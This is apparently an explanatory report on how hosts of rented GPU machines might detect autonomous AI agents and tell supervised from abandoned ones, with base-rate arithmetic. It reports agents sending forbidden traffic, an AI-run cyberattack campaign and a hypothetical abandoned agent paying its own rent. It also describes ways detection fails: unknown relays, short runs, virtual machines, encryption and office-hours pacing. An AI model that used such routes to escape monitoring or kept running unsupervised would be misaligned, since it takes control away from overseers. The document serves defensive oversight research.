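Agents have no single resource pattern, so a host who looked for one would mostly be detecting a particular kind of task. A host who recognises coding agents by their short bursts would probably miss the document agent, which keeps a huge index in memory and uses the processor steadily. On these readings it looks like a search engine or a database. The web-search agent spends most of its time waiting for other people's servers, as many ordinary programs do.

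### Agents on a university cluster

The administrators of a large shared computer have identified agents among ordinary users. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) studied a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs for nearly four weeks in July 2026, during which its 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs.

People and agents shared the same accounts, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart by account name. They instead examined *process ancestry*, the record of which program started which. They labelled a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, and as a person's if it descended from a terminal session with no agent in between. They excluded all other processes. One monitor checked the process list five times a second on the machines where users log in.

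Users with coding agents were 19.5% of the observed population but accounted for 55.8% of jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The paper attributes these totals to the users in one place and to the agents in another, so they may include jobs that people submitted by hand. Either way, agents were not rare on this cluster, and their work went beyond inference.

Command rate best distinguished agents from people. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. They also cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, often within minutes of the previous cancellation. Agents tended to change files with commands, while people opened a text editor. About a third of agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of people's, but by five minutes the shares were nearly equal, at 55.9% and 53.9%.

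A marketplace host with root could copy this method, but the labels depend on recognising the agent program. The method would label a home-made agent as a person if the tenant launched it from a terminal. If the agent began with the container's start command, it would have no terminal among its parent processes and would fall into the group the researchers left out. The speed difference is also only between agents and people typing, and an ordinary script can issue commands faster than either.

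The agents at Harvard also had users who had started them, and the university knew whose account they were on, although their work through nights and weekends might suggest that no person was involved.

### The same program with a different service

Canale and Soulis use their behavioural-twin argument to dispute that a host could recognise agents purely by what they do, without a list of known programs.

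Some jobs differ from an autonomous agent only in the names of the programs they run and the remote services they contact. For example, a script might contact a software catalogue where the agent contacts a model. A detector that ignores those names can't tell the two apart, whatever algorithm it uses.

This point is trivial, as the researchers say. The disagreement is over how many ordinary programs come close to being twins. The full results of their test give some idea of the number. The table counts a detection if it occurred in at least three of the five runs.

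| What the detector looked for | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| A script runner with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector: a known AI service or other AI-related traces, combined with behaviour | 12 | 0 |

Three of the four false alarms were twins that the researchers had built. The fourth was npm, a standard tool for installing JavaScript packages. On the same computer, the broadest behavioural rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program, so near-twins are evidently common on a programmer's machine.

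The perfect score of 12 out of 12 for Agent Detector, the researchers' own program, deserves less weight. The simulated agents never used a model, and they were unusually easy to find because they sent requests with an invalid key every five seconds and kept a shell open. The researchers had also corrected the detector after it failed on some of the same cases. Even at face value, the score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. When run with administrator rights, the detector found 11.

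The detector also missed all three cases meant to test its limits. One agent reached its model through an unknown relay written into the script. Another ran for only five seconds and ended before the scan. The third ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the Windows computer, where the detector couldn't see its processes.

### What root on Linux adds

Several of these failures come from checking a Windows laptop only once an hour and reading nothing private. A marketplace host can see more, because root on a Linux host machine can see the processes inside containers, which Canale and Soulis treat as out of reach. Root can also record each process as it starts, which would catch the five-second agent.

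The larger change is that root can read content. Agent Detector deliberately ignores prompts, whereas a host could copy them from memory or, with eBPF, as the program sends them. That breaks the tie between an agent and its twin. A host could check for an agent directly:

1. Find a process that sends text to a language model, whether on the machine or elsewhere.
2. Read a request and see whether it describes tools the model can use.
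3. Match the model's reply to a command, file change or web visit that follows it.
4. Check that the result goes back to the model in the next request.

The script that contacts a software catalogue fails at the first step, and a plain chatbot fails at the second. This procedure also works on a relay with an unfamiliar name, because the host can tell from the text that a model is at the other end.

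Nobody has measured how often such a check would fail on strangers' containers. One difficulty is that tenants may define "agent" differently. A customer-service bot that looks up an order and issues a refund passes all four steps, so it counts as an agent, but many tenants would call it a chatbot. The agent's tools may also run on a different machine, where the host can't see the actions.

The amount of evidence also varies with the software. On the test computer, Claude Code left traces in its program files, settings, extensions, history, connections and shells, while a home-made Python agent left only a connection and a shell. A host with root access can also read the Python agent's prompt and script, but has to know where to look. Any list of agents a host compiles is therefore likely to consist mostly of familiar products.

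### What security practitioners expect

Experts disagree about whether agents leave usable traces. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in security, AI and open-source investigation about how to detect AI systems outside human control. The interviews were confidential, so the paper identifies interviewees only by their kind of work.

A cybersecurity director called watching traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The most capable models need many GPUs, and few companies run them at scale. An agent that depends on such a model has to connect to one of those companies for every reasoning step, however well it hides its other activity.

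A software engineer who had built AI products took nearly the opposite view of technical traces. Agents and people increasingly use the same devices, browsers and connections, and the engineer said "it will be futile to try and determine the differences between them." The engineer advised treating an agent like any human suspect and concentrating on whether its output does harm.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The director's method finds programs that use a model, but the engineer objects that it doesn't separate an agent from a person using the same service. Bollinger and colleagues accept that ordinary developers now produce so much traffic to model services that volume alone is a poor signal. A self-hosted agent doesn't contact model providers at all. The engineer considered local models on computers costing under $5,000 too weak to worry about, but a tenant who rents an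 A100 isn't limited to such a computer.

Both speakers were also thinking mainly of outside observers. The paper treats operating system records as unavailable to investigators because reading them requires privileged access to the machine, which a marketplace host has. "Futile" is too strong for a host who can read an agent's prompts, although it may be about right for someone who can see only the router.

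In the paper's three interviews on behaviour, none of the experts trusted round-the-clock activity as a main clue, because an agent could limit its activity to office hours or work at an ordinary pace. They preferred to look for output out of proportion to the task, such as an attacker disguising an entire program when changing one function would do, or great technical skill directed at a trivial target.

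These are opinions, and the researchers had no confirmed cases to test them on. They also concern whether an AI did the work, not whether it was supervised, since a supervised agent could be just as excessively thorough as an unsupervised one. A security engineer also warned about the general approach of flagging whatever looks unusual, saying that after years of attempts, "we never really succeeded at that".

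### Looking for a person who isn't there

Finding an agent means finding something on the machine. Establishing that nobody directs it means ruling out a person who could be anywhere.

A company might rent a machine for a coding agent and have one engineer set it up, assign its work through an online bug list and review its changes on a code-sharing site. If the engineer leaves and nobody takes over, the agent can keep working, because the list still has bugs in it and the company account still pays the rent. On the day the engineer leaves, the processes, prompts and traffic on the host's machine stay the same. Any detector that uses only what is on the machine must therefore give the same result before and after the engineer leaves.

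The twin argument applies here too, and even reading the container's contents may not show whether a person is directing the agent. A conversation in the agent's transcript is evidence that somebody once gave it instructions. A recent message would be better evidence that someone is still involved, although another program could have written it. If there are no messages, the person may be working through a different system, or may have scheduled the job a month ago and be satisfied with the results.

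Canale and Soulis saw a mild version of this on their own computer. Their scan reported two AI services as active, but both were background programs that run whether or not anyone uses the application. They concluded that "active" meant only that the program was running, not that someone was using it.

It is also easy to make the opposite error and assume that nobody is in charge of a highly automated operation. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, describe a 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers used Claude Code, and agents carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign. An observer who sampled a random hour of that activity might well have seen no human decisions.

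Supervision can also fade gradually. One person Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected people to let agents do things they had never really approved, because checking had become tedious. An owner who approves every request without reading it is still there to answer for the agent but has more or less stopped directing it. The host could not tell from any machine reading whether an owner had reached that point.

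The best evidence would come from outside the machine. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent IDs, which are lasting credentials attached to an agent's traffic that others can check cryptographically. The proposal is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but a marketplace could ask for something similar. If the host could trace an ID to a company, and somebody there confirmed responsibility for the job, that would be much better evidence than any scan could give.

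A missing ID would prove very little while most agents don't have one, and a valid ID might outlast the person who obtained it. Asking the tenant is simpler, but a Vast.ai host has no established way to do that and would have to go through Vast.ai. An agent with an email account could write a convincing reply, so the marketplace would need to confirm the answer through something the agent didn't control, such as a call to a company's published number.

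### Four tenants on identical machines

Suppose a host has four identical machines, each with one H100 and a processor that supports encryption. Each tenant starts a plain Ubuntu container and logs in later, so the four manifests match.

The first tenant fine-tunes a model on old support emails. The second runs a public chatbot. The third is a company that runs a self-hosted coding agent and has its engineers review the agent's changes on another website. The fourth machine runs the same agent software and model, but the agent's owner has abandoned it. The agent covers the rent by fixing bugs for small payments.

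The table shows what the host could expect to see, based on how these jobs work. Nobody has run this comparison as an experiment.

| Signal | Fine-tuning job | Chatbot server | Company's agent | Autonomous agent | With encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Plain Ubuntu | Plain Ubuntu | Plain Ubuntu | Plain Ubuntu | Still visible, plus the request for encryption |
| GPU and power | Regular training steps | Busy when visitors write | Busy between tool calls | Busy between tool calls | Only power measured from outside |
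| Network | One large download, then little | Many incoming requests | Visits to code and package sites | Visits to code and package sites | Destinations and timing still visible |
| Processes | One long-running script | One model server | A model server, with shells and tests that come and go | The same | Hidden, unless the host can open a shell |
| Files | New copies of the weights | Weights that don't change | Code, transcripts and notes | Code, transcripts and notes | Hidden, unless the host can open a shell |
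| Text in memory | Old emails | Visitors' questions | Bug reports, tool lists and results | Bug reports, tool lists and results | Hidden |
| Instructions from a person | Perhaps a login at the start | Visitors' messages, but perhaps none from the owner | Perhaps none on this machine | None recent | Mostly hidden |

Without encryption, the host should be able to identify the fine-tuning job from the GPU readings and confirm it from the new weights files. The chatbot and the agents all run inference, so the host would tell them apart by their processes or, more reliably, by reading a few prompts.

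The company's agent and the autonomous one differ only in what their text mentions. The company's transcripts might name an engineer or an internal project, while the abandoned agent's notes might record that nobody has answered its questions for two months and that it has money for another week. A host who read those notes would have good reason to be suspicious. But a company could also give its agent a budget and ignore its questions, and an agent's notes may be wrong about its circumstances.

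If the two agents called an outside model through an API, their connections to the provider would make it easier for the host to notice that a model is involved, but wouldn't help the host distinguish one agent from the other.

Encryption removes most of the useful rows. The host could still identify the fine-tuning job with a power probe, assuming the probe works as well on an encrypted job as it did in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Incoming requests from many addresses would suggest the chatbot, while outgoing visits to package sites would suggest a coding job. A VPN would hide that difference in destinations. Because the host could no longer read the prompts, a programmer working over SSH would be as plausible an explanation as an agent. On Akash, readable logs might restore some of the lost evidence if the agent printed its work.

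Encryption can also hide the number of agents from a host. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system built for AMD's encrypted virtual machines and H100 GPUs that lets multiple agents share one virtual machine. The host would see one virtual machine, however many agents were running in it. Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log of the agents' actions, which a tenant could show to a host as reassurance. If the tenant had abandoned the agent, nobody would be there to share the log.

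### Cases so far

The detections on record come from people who knew more than a marketplace host would, and none involved a host identifying a stranger's agent as autonomous. ROME's developers traced forbidden network traffic to their agent using its training logs. Anthropic, which detected the Claude Code campaign, provided the model. Harvard's researchers found agents working for users with university accounts.

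In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that there were no confirmed, well-documented cases of a fully autonomous AI carrying out a rogue attack. This doesn't rule out agents having run without an owner, since an abandoned agent might do something harmless, such as fixing bugs. The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that no such attacks had happened. One of their interviewees said that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, because they can stop it without knowing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe knowledge of how attacking agents look and behave as "almost entirely lacking".

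### One target in 10,000 leases

Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if autonomous agents were rare. Suppose one lease in 10,000 runs one. No study above gives error rates for detecting them, so this example uses the rates from Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, which caught 98.9% of its targets (its *recall*) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. An actual detector of autonomous agents would very probably do worse.

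If the host checks each lease once, the expected results are:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.989 = about 1
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.0306 = about 306

Only about 0.3% of the alarms would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of leases that are targets, *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table varies *p* and holds *r* and *f* fixed.

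| Targets among 10,000 leases | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |

The top row is close to the conditions of the original test, where well over half the runs were training and 97.4% of the alarms were right. That figure wouldn't hold in a search for something rare. If only one run in 10,000 were a target, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.01% for half its alarms to be right.

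At ten minutes per alarm, a host would need about 51 hours to check all 307. The host would also have to read the files of about 306 tenants who had done nothing unusual, which TensorDock's agreement forbids without the company's written consent.

The borrowed rates apply to single 30-second windows, and a real lease contains many such windows. An ordinary job would trigger roughly seven false alarms an hour, so a host who investigated after any single alarm would investigate nearly every tenant.

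If the errors are independent, requiring alarms in three separate windows in a row would cut the expected false alarms from 306 to about 0.3 while still catching the target about 97% of the time. A host could also raise the detector's alarm threshold, which Rahman and Tajdari expect compute providers to prefer, but the detector would then miss more targets.

The errors that matter most here would not be independent from one window to the next. If 1% of ordinary jobs consistently looked like the target, they would produce about 100 false alarms however many windows the host examined. Supervised agents are jobs of this kind. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 leases ran the same software as the autonomous agent, but with a person in charge of each. Even a perfect agent detector would list all 501 leases, and the host could not tell from it which one was autonomous, however long it watched.

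A specific complaint narrows the search far more. Suppose a website's owner reports an attack, and the host's connection records show 20 leases that could have been responsible. At the borrowed error rates, there would be about 0.6 false alarms among them, alongside the true one. The host could then examine one or two containers, with the marketplace's permission, and ask whoever rented them to explain the traffic.
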